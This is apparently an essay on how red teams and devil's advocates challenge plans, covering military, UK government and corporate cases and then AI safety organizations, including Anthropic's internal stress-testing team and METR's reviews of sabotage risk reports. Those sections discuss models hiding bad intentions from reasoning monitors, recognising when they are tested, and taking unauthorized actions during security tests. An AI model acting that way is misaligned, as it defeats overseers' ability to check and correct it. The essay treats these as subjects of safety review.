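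Confidence in an estimate matters when the decision-maker can wait. Friedman and Zeckhauser suggest that analysts use "confidence" to describe how far their estimate might move if they learned more. Suppose the president would order the raid at any estimate above 50 per cent, and the present estimate is 60. If another month of surveillance could move it only to 55 or 65, he would order the raid anyway, so waiting would gain nothing. If it could move the estimate to 95 or 10, waiting might prevent a disastrous mistake, though bin Laden could leave in the meantime. The CIA had already watched the compound for months, so there was little reason to expect quick proof.

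Leiter used his red team's findings in much this way. According to Bergen, Leiter told Obama that even a 40 per cent chance was far better than anything they had had in ten years. The red team had lowered the estimate without arguing against the raid. It also gave Obama some assurance that the leading theory had held up when people who had not developed it looked for alternatives.

Bin Laden's presence at the compound doesn't show that the red team's 40 per cent estimate was wrong, because events with a 40 per cent chance happen often. If you had thought the 95 per cent and 40 per cent estimates equally likely to be right, finding him there should make you about 70 per cent sure of the higher one (0.95 / (0.95 + 0.40)). If the troops had found a drug dealer's family instead, people might now criticise the president for ignoring his red team. To learn more about which estimate was better,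 you would need many estimates from the same analysts.

### Why famous cases can't give a success rate

We know about most of these reviews because of later events or because somebody leaked them. The press covered the head of the Israeli unit because Hamas attacked ten days after his last warning. If Hamas had not attacked that October, the public would probably not know about his warnings, just as it doesn't know about others that proved wrong.

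If devil's advocates gave 100 serious warnings that leaders ignored, and disaster followed ten of them, journalists and inquiries would study those ten. The advocates would have been right in every case studied, but in only one in ten overall. That rate may still be high enough to justify precautions that take little money or effort, but it is much lower than a reader of the famous cases would expect.

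The selection can also make red teams look less useful than they are. When a planner moves a landing site after a red team objects and the operation goes well, there is no inquiry, and there may be no record of the objection. We therefore hear much more about leaders who ignored a red team than about those who listened.

A single case is enough to show that a review can fail in a particular way. Israel's leaders received a written challenge to their main assumption and still left the border thinly defended. Bush got an independent panel that was as one-sided as the analysts it opposed. Joint Forces Command let its red cell win and then took away the tactics that had worked. An organization setting up a review can check whether it has guarded against each of these problems, although the cases don't show how common they are.

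Finding out how often devil's advocates help would require studying all their reviews, including those that no disaster followed. The Israeli unit has existed since 1974, so its archive should contain decades of papers on wars that did and did not happen. A list of all its predictions, the army's response to each, and what happened next would be far more informative than the four warnings of September 2023.

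## What inquiries, interviews and surveys found

A Pentagon advisory panel and an American researcher both gathered the experience of people who had watched many red teams, which can reveal patterns that no single famous case would show. In Britain, two public inquiries concluded that officials had faced too little challenge before a disaster, and the government has published some of what it did in response.

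### Why red teams fail, according to the Defense Science Board

The Defense Science Board, whose complaint about the confused meaning of "red team" preceded the US Army's school, published *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* in September 2003. It applied the term to groups that play an enemy, to devil's advocates and to outside advisory boards, and thought the Pentagon made too little use of them. It described five typical ways in which a red team fails:

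- The team does not take its assignment seriously.
- It loses its independence and becomes part of the bureaucracy it was supposed to challenge.
- It is so far removed from decision-makers that they ignore it.
- It has too little contact with the planners, who come to see it as one more critic on the sidelines.
- It leaks its findings, and decision-makers stop trusting it.

Making a red team as independent as possible doesn't avoid all of these problems. A team that sits with the planners hears about a plan early but may share their assumptions after a year, while a team in another building keeps its own view but may first see the plan when it is too late to change. The board wanted red teams to be independent but accountable, and to deal with the planners often. It also thought they needed carefully chosen members, a senior leader who would protect them, and an organization that tolerated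 criticism from its own people.

One of the board's better examples was a Navy programme that had been looking since the 1970s for ways an enemy might find American missile submarines. Engineers can test whether a submarine is detectable, so the Navy could check many of its red team's claims. Reviewers of a five-year strategy can rarely test their claims this way.

The board relied on briefings and its members' long experience, and did not compare projects with red teams to similar projects without them. The five failures it identified make a useful checklist, but an organization can't learn from them which failure is most common, or how often a team that avoids all five improves a plan.

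### Two hundred interviews

Micah Zenko, then a researcher at the Council on Foreign Relations, interviewed more than 200 people for his book *Red Team* (2015). They included military officers, intelligence officials and security testers who break into buildings or computer networks, so only some of them reviewed plans. He drew six best practices from what they told him:

1. The boss must support the red team.
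2. The team should be far enough outside the organization to be objective, and close enough to understand it.
3. Its members should be fearless sceptics with the tact to get a hearing.
4. They should have many methods, so that people cannot predict what they will do.
5. The organization must be willing to hear bad news and act on it.
6. It should use red teams often enough to find problems, but not so often that they wear everyone out.

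These overlap a good deal with the Defense Science Board's conditions. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both drew heavily on the same fairly small group of American practitioners, who had read one another's work and sometimes trained together.

Interviews can help explain why a planner stopped listening or how a red team won over a hostile colonel, but they are a poor way to learn whether red teaming works. People usually believe their own work matters, and researchers can more easily reach members of a team that still exists than members of one that its organization closed as useless. Participants may also remember the same event differently. For example, a red teamer may remember persuading a general to move a supply depot, while the general remembers having already decided to move it.

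Some of the best practices are also nearly true by definition. If practitioners count a review as successful when the boss acted on it, they will report that successful reviews had supportive bosses. A boss who welcomes criticism may also make better decisions for other reasons, such as hiring people who speak up. To separate these explanations, a researcher would need to record each red team's findings on the day of delivery and separately ask the sponsor which ones were new to them.

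### The Iraq Inquiry and the defence ministry's challenge office

The Iraq Inquiry, chaired by John Chilcot, reported in July 2016 that Britain had based its policy on flawed intelligence and assessments that should have been challenged but were not. The UK Ministry of Defence's handbook uses the inquiry to argue for red teaming. A Modern Civil Service, a government blog, also links the inquiry to the Secretary of State's Office of Net Assessment and Challenge (SONAC), a unit inside the Ministry. Net assessment means comparing one's own long-term strengths and weaknesses with a rival's.

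The inquiry was probably only one cause. Policy Exchange's *The MoD’s newly independent ‘net assessment’ capability can make a huge difference* (2022) says the office was established in January 2022, more than five years after Chilcot reported. Policy Exchange, a think tank, had argued for such a unit in 2018, and the then defence secretary promised one that December. The think tank has an interest in claiming credit, but the dates fit its account.

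The Ministry of Defence gave the office responsibility for strategic analysis, net assessment, developing doctrine and red teaming. It appointed the historian Rob Johnson as director, according to the ministry's *Announcement of new Director appointed to the Secretary of State’s Office*. The office reported directly to the defence secretary, which gave it the high-level protection that the Defense Science Board had recommended, though its staff still belonged to the department.

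By November 2023 the office claimed to have run almost 40 formal red-team exercises in two and a half years, about 16 a year, and dozens of informal ones. The period starts before January 2022, so the total seems to include work done while the office was still being set up. Some of the exercises were rapid reviews to support decisions on Ukraine. The office also invited people across defence to submit papers that disagreed with current thinking, and held quarterly meetings for other departments that did similar work. According to the blog, challenge "is not always successful" but is worthwhile. The blog doesn't include the number of plans that changed as a result.

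The Office of Net Assessment and Challenge did not grow as much as ministers intended. In September 2023 it had 20 civilian and 10 military staff and hoped to have 37 by the following spring, according to a written answer to Parliament (Shapps, 2023). Two years later it had about 30.

By then an MP had asked whether the defence secretary was going to abolish the office. *Ministry of Defence* (Pollard, 2025) answered that he had no plans to, and that the office would keep running red teams and war games with outside experts. Its leadership did change. Malcolm Chalmers, previously deputy director of the defence think tank RUSI, became the defence secretary's strategic adviser in August 2025, according to RUSI's *Malcolm Chalmers*. He was also to be head of review and challenge and take on many of the duties of the office's former director. Pollard said Chalmers was not a direct replacement,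 and that a civil servant at deputy-director level would run the office day to day.

Chalmers brought standing and outside experience, but the job combines two roles that are hard to reconcile. Pollard said the post-holder would work closely with the strategy directorate and help keep the department's strategy coherent, while also setting tasks for the people who challenge that strategy. Someone who has helped improve a strategy may be reluctant to commission a harsh review of it. But Chalmers would know which parts were weak, and the defence secretary would probably listen to him. The Ministry has not since announced the office's closure, so the office has probably survived into 2026 without a full-time director of its own.

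### What the Covid-19 Inquiry asked for

In July 2024, Heather Hallett's Covid-19 Inquiry published its first report, on how well the UK had prepared for a pandemic. She found that ministers had not heard a wide enough range of scientific opinion and had not questioned their advisers enough, and that groupthink had often weakened the advice.

In Recommendation 9 of its *Inquiry Recommendations*, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry asks the governments of the UK, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland to each use red teams to challenge the principles, evidence, policies and advice behind their preparations for major emergencies. The teams should be "brought in from outside of government and the Civil Service". This is stricter than the Ministry of Defence's guidance, which lets an officer from elsewhere in the same organization join a red team. The teams' remit also extends beyond plans, so they could object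 that a government was preparing for the wrong kind of pandemic.

The UK Government (2025) agreed in its January reply that red teams were effective. It pointed to the community of red teamers that the Ministry of Defence's challenge office had brought together, and to Cabinet Office exercises on emerging threats. It promised to strengthen red teaming at the centre of government, with help from the Government Office for Science, and to make clear to departments when they should use it. In the previous six months, more than 680 civil servants had taken a crisis-management course that covered red teaming. The government also planned eight standing groups of scientific and technical experts, each with an independent chair, to question its assessment of national risks.

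The reply did not accept that red teams had to come from outside. *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report* (Markson, 2025) called ministers "non-committal" on this point. The courses may well help civil servants notice weak assumptions, but a trained official still has a career in the department whose plan is under review. The expert groups are closer to what Hallett wanted, though their job was to review the assessment of each risk, not to attack the plan for dealing with it.

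### What the UK government delivered

In July 2025 the UK Government scheduled a red-teaming pilot for that autumn, before a full assessment of the country's emergency capabilities in January and February 2026. The lessons would shape a broader red-teaming service, led by the Government Office for Science and due in autumn 2026, which the Cabinet Office and other departments could call on case by case.

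A year later the UK Government (2026) reported that it had set up its first dedicated function to red-team its National Capabilities Assessment, an internal review of whether the country could cope with its reasonable worst-case scenarios. The red-team sessions covered all 23 response capabilities, and the government said it was dealing with the "systemic findings". It did not publish these findings in its progress report, and the only supporting body it named was the Government Office for Science, which is part of government.

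The Cabinet Office designed a programme in which panels of experts from outside government would examine plans for the most serious emergencies. It ran a pilot with the UK Resilience Academy in December 2025, but by mid-2026 it had not launched the full programme.

| | Who does the challenging | What they examine | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red teaming of the capabilities assessment | A new government function, supported by the Government Office for Science | 23 response capabilities | Carried out for the 2026 assessment |
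| Expert groups | Scientific and technical experts with independent chairs | The assessment of each national risk | Five of eight groups working by July 2025, and the rest due by early 2026 |
| Independent panels | Experts from outside government | Plans for the most serious emergencies | Pilot in December 2025 |
| Red-teaming service | Led by the Government Office for Science | Departments' risk plans, case by case | Due in autumn 2026 |

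This is progress, since the government had no dedicated function of this kind before. But the red teaming the government has completed is not the external kind Hallett asked for, and the external panels have only had a trial. By early October 2026 there was no public sign that the new service had started, although autumn was not over.

What a red team examines matters as much as who is on it. Before Covid-19, the government based its worst-case pandemic scenario on influenza. A red team that asked whether hospitals could cope with that scenario might have found a shortage of beds without questioning the choice of influenza. The government says it has since widened its pandemic planning to all five routes of transmission, and the expert groups can question the scenarios themselves. But an assessment that starts from agreed scenarios is still narrower than a review of "principles" and "evidence".

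Departments will also decide when to call on the new service. Those most confident in their plans may be the least likely to ask, even if those plans are flawed. The external panels have a similar weakness, because the Cabinet Office is setting them up and now also helps lead the planning for every such emergency. It could reduce this conflict of interest by letting someone else, such as a parliamentary committee, choose the panel members and the plans they review.

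The government also promised a red-team component in Exercise Pegasus, its large pandemic rehearsal of autumn 2025. Early findings went into a new pandemic strategy in March 2026, but the government aims to deliver the full report only in winter 2026, although the inquiry had asked for reports on such exercises within three months. Until the full report appears, outsiders can judge little about what the red team questioned or whether anyone took its challenges into account.

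Scotland has reported less. Its government had promised to work out by July 2025 how it might make further use of red teaming and outside scrutiny. According to the Scottish Government's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry* (2026), by January 2026 it had continued to work with the UK government on red-teaming capacity, and its National Centre for Resilience had held workshops with academics, practitioners and people with lived experience. Topics included misinformation and how to involve disabled people in emergency planning. The workshops brought in outsiders with useful knowledge, but discussing misinformation in general does not test whether a particular plan will fail.

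### Executives who disagree

Research on companies can compare many firms instead of studying one disaster. Samba, Van Knippenberg and Miller (2018), in *The impact of strategic dissent on organizational outcomes*, combined results from 78 articles on strategic dissent, meaning differences between top managers' ideas, preferences and beliefs about their firm's direction. They concluded that these differences, on average, harm the managers' relationships and the way they share, discuss and combine information, although many people expect such differences to improve decisions.

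They used a meta-analytic path analysis, which pools the correlations from many studies and fits them to a chain of causes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that dissent has an effect of −0.3 on how well managers share information, and that sharing information has an effect of 0.4 on the quality of their decisions. The effect of dissent by that route is

−0.3 × 0.4 = −0.12

where each figure is in standard deviations. The calculation is only as good as the assumed direction of the arrows. Managers of a failing firm have more to argue about, so poor results may cause some of the dissent. A correlation between the two would look much the same either way.

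Even if the harm is real, commissioning a red team would not necessarily cause it. Two executives who disagree about whether to sell a division may have been fighting about it for years, and one may lose a job if the other wins. They will probably also need each other's cooperation on other work. A commissioned review has a set question and an end date, and outside reviewers can leave when it is over. The studies measured how far managers' views differed, and those views can differ widely even when nobody speaks up in meetings. A red team is supposed to bring such disagreements into the open.

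Unlike the students in the pilot-selection experiment, executives may also want different results, and more information won't resolve that disagreement. The meta-analysis is therefore a good reason not to assume that having more executives who disagree is enough to improve an organization. It provides little evidence on whether those executives would benefit from a well-run outside review. Samba and colleagues discuss ways to help management teams benefit from their differences.

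### Failures where somebody did object

Public inquiries can collect documents and question witnesses under oath, so they are often the best source on what went wrong. They are much less reliable on what would have prevented it, because they start from a disaster. When an inquiry finds that nobody challenged the plan, it recommends more challenge. But if most plans never face an outside review, most failed plans won't have faced one either, even if review does nothing to prevent failure.

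An inquiry that looks only at failures would find nearly the same thing whether outside review was useless or very valuable. For example, a government might make 1,000 major plans and have outsiders review 100 of them. If one in five of the 900 unreviewed plans fails, that is 180 failures. If review does nothing, 20 of the reviewed plans also fail, and 90 per cent of all failures had no review. If review halves the failure rate, only 10 reviewed plans fail, and the figure rises to about 95 per cent.

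The inquiries' evidence is also more mixed than their recommendations suggest. The Iraq Inquiry found that people had explicitly identified the risks of the aftermath before the invasion, including internal strife, Iranian interference and al-Qaeda activity. Officials had these warnings but did not prepare adequately. Before Covid-19, a 2016 rehearsal called Exercise Cygnus found that the UK was not ready for a severe flu pandemic. An outside red team might have questioned the focus on flu, but ministers had already been told that the country was unprepared.

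Zenko describes a similar case in the United States, where a Federal Aviation Administration red team repeatedly got past airport security before September 2001 and the agency did little in response. The warnings of Israel's devil's advocate unit also went unheeded. When leaders already ignore good warnings, hiring more people to warn them may change very little.

To address this problem in emergency exercises, Hallett recommended that governments publish a plan within six months of each exercise, saying what they will do about the findings and which body will do it. Recommendation 9, on red teams, sets no such deadline. She did ask governments to report to their legislatures at least every three years on which recommendations about major risks they had accepted or rejected, and these could include a red team's. A department that had to answer each of its red team's main findings in public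 would find them harder to ignore, but it might also choose a less critical red team.

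## What AI safety organizations have tried so far

No AI safety nonprofit or funder seems to have published a red team's review of its own theory of change, though some may have commissioned one privately. Most of the criticism that organizations in the field have published is about AI models, safeguards or particular calculations, although some of it comes close to questioning a strategy.

### The 2022 criticism contest

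Effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and careful reasoning to do as much good as possible, has supplied much of the money and staff for AI safety work. In 2022 it held a Criticism and Red Teaming Contest. The FTX Future Fund's regranting programme paid for the contest and the Centre for Effective Altruism helped organize it, according to *Announcing a contest EA Criticism and Red Teaming*. The judges received 341 entries and awarded $120,000 to 31 of them.

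Anyone could enter, and the organizers chose the judges. At least two judges were affiliated with CEA, and judges generally recused themselves when they had a conflict of interest. The judges cast nearly 800 votes in total, but an entry could lose after only two judges had voted on it.

Two of the ten largest awards went to work on AI. Jennifer Lin won $20,000 for reviewing Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which compared the computing power transformative AI would need with quantities from biology, such as the computation performed by evolution, to forecast when it might arrive. Lin objected that evolution is a useful guide only if researchers can specify a set of algorithms that contains a generally intelligent one and that they can search efficiently, which nobody knew how to do. Her criticism mattered for strategy because many people in AI safety relied on forecasts like Cotra's.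 A group that trains doctoral students, for example, needs to know whether transformative AI is five years away or thirty. The judges complained that Lin said too little about how to make decisions while the forecast was in doubt.

Haydn Belfield won $5,000 for an essay that used the history of nuclear weapons to warn that well-meaning AI researchers could convince themselves they were in a race with a dangerous rival. The essay is closer to red teaming a strategy, though the judges found its recommendations vague.

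Other winners reviewed whole organizations or programmes. One anonymous author listed problems at CEA, including understaffing and too few evaluations of its own projects. Nuño Sempere examined $200 million in criminal-justice grants from Open Philanthropy, which was also a major funder of AI safety, and estimated that they had done less good than its global health grants. These reviews come closest to a published red team of a nonprofit's or funder's theory of change, but neither organization commissioned its review, and neither review was about AI safety.

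The clearest change came from an entry that won $1,000. It recalculated the value of deworming programmes recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and argued that GiveWell had underestimated how much the benefits fade over time. GiveWell agreed that a correction would make the programmes look less cost-effective, and said that making it earlier would have redirected $2 million to $8 million in grants. A much broader critique of GiveWell's models won $25,000, even though the judges were not sure it should change any of GiveWell's recommendations. Critics could do this work because GiveWell publishes its calculations, whereas few AI safety groups have a theory of change that anyone could check in a spreadsheet.

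Nobody had to reply to a winning entry. Sempere had submitted a critique privately and sent it to the organization it criticized. The judges encouraged him to report within 12 months on how the organization had dealt with it, or to publish the critique if its main claims were still unanswered, which was the closest thing to a deadline.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who often writes about AI, objected in *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest* that the contest's organizers took effective altruism's core assumptions as given and signalled to critics that they should soften their criticism. The judges gave him $1,000, although many of them disagreed with him. One judge repeated a suggestion that a second panel of people strongly opposed to effective altruism should also judge the entries. The organizers could then have seen how much their own assumptions affected the results.

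FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder's money paid for the prizes, collapsed that November, weeks after the judges announced the winners. One unsuccessful entry had warned that relying on the founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, created conflicts of interest. This was a good warning about dependence on a donor, but it did not predict fraud, and outside essayists had no access to FTX's accounts. With 341 entries, it isn't surprising that one touched on what went wrong next.

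### Critics nobody invited

In 2023 a group of anonymous critics published assessments of two AI safety laboratories, Redwood Research and Conjecture, on the Effective Altruism Forum. Both laboratories replied voluntarily. Readers could compare the criticisms with the replies, but the critics' anonymity made it harder to judge what they knew or whether they had something to gain.

A more recent dispute was about strategy itself. Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, has a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Earlier versions committed the company to keeping the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0, adopted in February 2026, separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others continued,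 the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research.

The objection in Belfield's essay applies to this argument, because a company that believes its rivals are more dangerous can use it to justify almost any speed. The argument could still be correct. A red team would ask how much influence Anthropic gains over other developers by staying at the frontier, and whether its presence there makes them go faster.

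In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz wrote that the company had broken promises on which people had based important decisions. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization, was more favourable in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It preferred honesty about constraints to commitments that a company wouldn't keep, but worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The person who had led the policy's rewrite publicly accepted significant responsibility for it. He conceded that people could easily have thought the old policy bound Anthropic to pause unilaterally, and that the company was responsible for that impression.

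The critics had no special access, and Anthropic did not have to answer them. But according to the policy's change log (Anthropic, 2026), the company made two clarifications in April after readers pointed out unclear wording. One defined more precisely what would count as a doubling in the rate of AI progress, and the other confirmed that the company remained free to pause. Anthropic said neither significantly changed the policy's substance.

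### Anthropic's internal reviewers

Evan Hubinger founded Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team in early 2024. Its stated mission was to red team the company's methods for making AI models behave as intended and for testing them, and to show by experiment how those methods could fail.

The team's job has also included reviewing documents. Hubinger (2024), in *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, calls it a "second line of defense". One group of employees tests a model and designs safeguards, and Hubinger's team looks for flaws in their reports before the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's scaling policy, decide what to do. This resembles the US Army's practice of putting a red team on a commander's staff. Hubinger's team sees confidential material and can reach the people in charge, but its members work for the company whose claims they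 are checking.

Hubinger's team can test some of its objections, which reviewers of a strategy can rarely do. If a safety report relies on an audit to detect hidden goals, for example, the team can train a model to have a hidden goal and see whether the auditors find it. There is no similar experiment for a strategic question such as whether competitors would copy Anthropic's safety practices.

In October 2025 Anthropic published the stress-testing team's review of a pilot report on sabotage, meaning actions a model takes on its own that help cause a later catastrophe. The report concluded that the risk from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 model was very low but not negligible. Anthropic had asked the team and an outside organization to review the report as a trial of a possible future system of accountability (Anthropic, 2025). Both reviewers agreed with the overall conclusion but doubted some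 of the evidence and reasoning.

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) says that the reviews and the drafting led the company to substantially revise its account of how sabotage might happen, and supported changes to how it trained models. Bowman and colleagues largely agreed with the reviewers, but did not endorse every concern and published without waiting for consensus. That is reasonable as long as readers can see both sides, since a red team that could veto a report would be deciding whether to publish it.

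### METR's reviews

The outside reviewer was METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. Anthropic sent it a draft in August 2025 that included the confidential passages, and also shared the internal team's review. METR then wrote its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

METR gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. One concerned the reasoning a model writes before it answers, which a company can read for signs of bad intentions. If training penalizes a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to leave them out, which makes innocent-looking reasoning weaker evidence of good intentions. Anthropic first indicated that such training pressure had been negligible. After METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

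This is probably the best example so far of an outside challenge improving an AI company's safety argument. Like an assumptions review, it required evidence for something the planners had considered settled. METR also asked to interview employees who had not seen their employer's answers, in case the company had misrepresented anything. It found no substantial inconsistencies, but had interviewed only one person by the time it published.

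An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones. Anthropic had fixed many of the original problems, but some issues in the final version were new, so the drop is not an exact count of the fixes. One remaining issue was whether a model could learn to hide bad motives by habit, without ever reasoning about it in writing. METR thought this was possible but unlikely to create much risk with a model as limited as Opus 4.

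Because METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement, Anthropic checked the review before publication. METR says the check was meant to catch confidential information and that Anthropic made no changes.

Two more reviews followed in 2026. In March, METR agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, was very low but not negligible. It thought Anthropic's tests might be less reliable than claimed if the model could tell it was being tested. METR said Anthropic had again shared an unredacted version of its report along with other materials.

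The May review was harsher. Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low, relying partly on a survey about use of the model. METR (2026) said the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, wording and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only this evidence, but it agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. METR also assessed the changes Anthropic planned to make, and its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) still found the support inadequate.

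A sponsor who had asked METR only whether the risk was low would have been told yes and missed the problem. The same can happen with a theory of change when reviewers agree with the plan for reasons it doesn't give. The planners may then rely on the same weak evidence in their next plan, where it could lead them to the wrong answer.

Timing limited what these reviews could change. Opus 4.6 had been in public use for weeks when METR finished its March review, and METR said it would have been less confident without that experience. METR's criticism could improve the next report or lead to new safeguards, but could not affect the decision to release the model. There is no public evidence that any of the three reviews stopped or delayed a release.

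### When Anthropic has to seek outside review

Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, requires an outside review only if a report meets both of two conditions: it covers a model that can automate AI research to the degree set out in the policy, and its public version leaves out too much for readers to judge the conclusions themselves.

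The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, can also request a review. Since April it has also had the power to approve reviewers, which makes it harder for management to choose someone friendly. Reviewers must have relevant expertise, no financial interest in the company and good reasons to be candid. They see nearly everything in the report and can publish their criticism as long as they protect confidential information.

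These rules on independence and access are stronger than those in the UK Ministry of Defence's handbook. But the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still normally decide whether a risk assessment is adequate, and Anthropic does not have to answer a reviewer's findings in writing. It asks for comments within 30 days and only aims to have the review finished before the company's board and the trust consider the report.

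The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the trust had not requested a review of the August 2026 Risk Report. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that in the trust's place he would at least request one next time. The trust may have had good reasons, such as a shortage of qualified reviewers. But if it never uses its power to request reviews, Anthropic's reports will often depend on internal review or on outside reviews that management chooses to arrange.

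### Does anyone review the strategy?

Anthropic's Risk Reports contain some strategy. The February 2026 edition has a section called "Our current strategy" that covers favouring especially beneficial uses of AI, making safety practices practical, and informing the world about AI. The report also weighs the risks of the company's work against the benefits.

This section comes close to a theory of change. For example, if Anthropic shows that a safeguard is affordable, other companies may adopt it and the industry may become safer. A red team could look for cases where competitors copied a safeguard and ask whether they would have adopted it anyway. METR's May review covered a different section, on automated research. A full outside review under the policy would include the strategy, because Anthropic must share every section with at least one reviewer. But the policy asks for reviewers who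 are experts in testing AI models, and they may know much less about how competitors or governments behave.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to call for third-party evaluators to work inside AI companies. He committed Anthropic to this, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators inside a company could learn about a decision while there was still time to change it, but they might gradually adopt the company's assumptions, a risk the Defense Science Board warned about in red teams. Neither company has clearly given evaluators the job of questioning its strategy, and full access to a model may not include the right to ask why the company is building it.

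Organizations can also review accidents. After its models took unauthorized actions during security tests, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it planned to work with METR on an independent review. Such a review can reveal mistaken assumptions, but only after they have caused trouble.

### Tabletop games

AI safety groups also use games to think about strategy. In Intelligence Rising and a game run by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, players take roles such as the leaders of AI companies and governments, and respond to one another as the technology advances. These games are similar to a red cell. Someone who assumes that companies will cooperate after a frightening test result may reconsider when the player running a rival company refuses to slow down.

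These games are usually designed to explore a possible future rather than to test one organization's plan. Their results also depend on the scenario and on the people who decide what each move achieves, as in the US Navy's war games. If the organizers assume very fast AI progress, a plan that needs ten years will fail in the game, but that failure is not evidence that progress will be that fast.

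There is little public evidence about what players did differently after the games. A player may call a game eye-opening and still keep the same plan. In the experiments on conflicting advice, students valued the advice but did not make better predictions, so players' enthusiasm is weak evidence that a game improved their decisions.

### Compared with government red teams

Military and government guidance asks for a sponsor who will act on criticism, and for critics who are independent and well informed. The Covid-19 Inquiry would add a public account of which recommendations a government accepted. The AI safety record meets these conditions only in part:

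| | Who chose the critics | Their access | Duty to respond | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 contest | Critics chose themselves, organizers chose judges | Mostly public material | None | GiveWell accepted a fault in its deworming estimate |
| 2023 laboratory critiques | Critics themselves | No formal access | None | Both laboratories replied |
| Criticism of Anthropic's 2026 policy | Critics themselves | Published policy | None | Two clarifications |
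| Stress-testing team | Anthropic | Confidential reports | Leaders receive its comments but need not answer them | Revisions to the 2025 report |
| METR's reviews | Anthropic | Confidential reports and answers from staff | None | A corrected claim about training, among other revisions |

Critics without a sponsor could question anything, including whether an organization should exist, but they often had to guess at what its leaders knew. Anthropic's reviewers knew much more, but they mostly addressed whether a model was safe enough. An AI safety organization that wants its strategy tested would have to give outsiders the kind of access Anthropic's reviewers had and let them question anything.

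Such reviews are rare, even though a small nonprofit has fewer secrets than Anthropic and could show a few reviewers its whole plan in an afternoon. It may be more worried that its funders would read a frank list of its weaknesses just before deciding whether to renew a grant. A funder could reduce that fear by promising not to penalize groups for publishing criticism, and the promise would be more believable if the funder had first published a review of its own strategy.

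## How an AI safety organization could test its theory of change

A hypothetical nonprofit with 20 staff builds evaluations, which are tests of what an AI model can do, so that developers will delay releasing unsafe models. Its figures and review are also invented, but its plan resembles those of real groups. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* describes how Apollo expected its tests to reduce risk and discusses some of the assumptions behind that expectation.

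### Five steps and their odds

Suppose that a leading developer will build at least one unsafe model in the next three years. The plan succeeds if the nonprofit's test leads that developer to delay the release, and the delay prevents serious harm. The staff write down five steps and give each a probability:

| Step | Chance, if the earlier steps have happened | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
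| The nonprofit builds a test that measures a dangerous capability | 0.8 | 80% |
| The developer runs it before release | 0.7 | 56% |
| The unsafe model gets an alarming result | 0.6 | 34% |
| The developer delays the release | 0.5 | 17% |
| The delay prevents serious harm | 0.7 | 12% |

The chance that the whole plan works is

0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.118

or about 12 per cent. Now suppose a review finds little evidence that developers delay releases because of outsiders' tests, and the staff cut that figure from 0.5 to 0.25. The plan's chance falls to about 6 per cent.

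Halving any of the other figures would have the same effect, so reviewers can't use the multiplication to decide which figure to examine. Asking which figure the nonprofit could raise is more useful. A perfect test would raise the plan's chance of success only from 12 to 15 per cent. Raising the chance of a delay from 0.5 to 0.75 would bring it to 18 per cent, but an organization made up mostly of engineers will probably prefer to work on the test.

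### Why the 12 per cent can mislead

Multiplying five guesses compounds small errors. The plan has a 24 per cent chance of success if every figure in the table should be 0.1 higher, and a 5 per cent chance if every figure should be 0.1 lower. Nobody can estimate a developer's behaviour to within ten percentage points, so the staff should not treat either 12 or 6 per cent as a forecast.

In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky warns against this kind of calculation. He gives the example of the forecaster Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican nomination and gave him a 2 per cent chance, about what six even chances multiply to. Trump's win doesn't by itself prove that estimate wrong, but Yudkowsky's main explanation, quoted in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), is a good one. A forecaster has to judge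 each later stage as if the earlier ones had already happened, and a Trump who had won the early contests would be a stronger candidate than the one Silver was looking at.

A developer that has let outsiders test its model is probably more cautious than most, so staff who picture a typical developer will underestimate the chance of a delay.

The calculation also leaves out other ways to succeed. After an alarming result, a developer might release the model on time but with extra safeguards. If that prevents serious harm in 30 per cent of the cases where there is no delay, the plan's chance is

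0.336 × (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.168

where 0.336 is the chance of reaching an alarming result. When the review halves the chance of a delay, this becomes

0.336 × (0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.3) = 0.134

The same finding now lowers the plan's chance of success from 17 to 13 per cent, a fall of a fifth rather than a half. Reviewers who forgot about safeguards might tell the nonprofit to abandon a plan that needs only a small change.

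Planners can make the opposite mistake by listing many routes and adding up their chances. Both routes here fail if the test is bad, so their chances of success are not independent. A planner who likes the plan can always think of another route, so each extra one needs its own evidence.

### The review in order

The nonprofit's review has nine parts. The table shows the kind of evidence behind each part and the total staff and reviewer time it takes.

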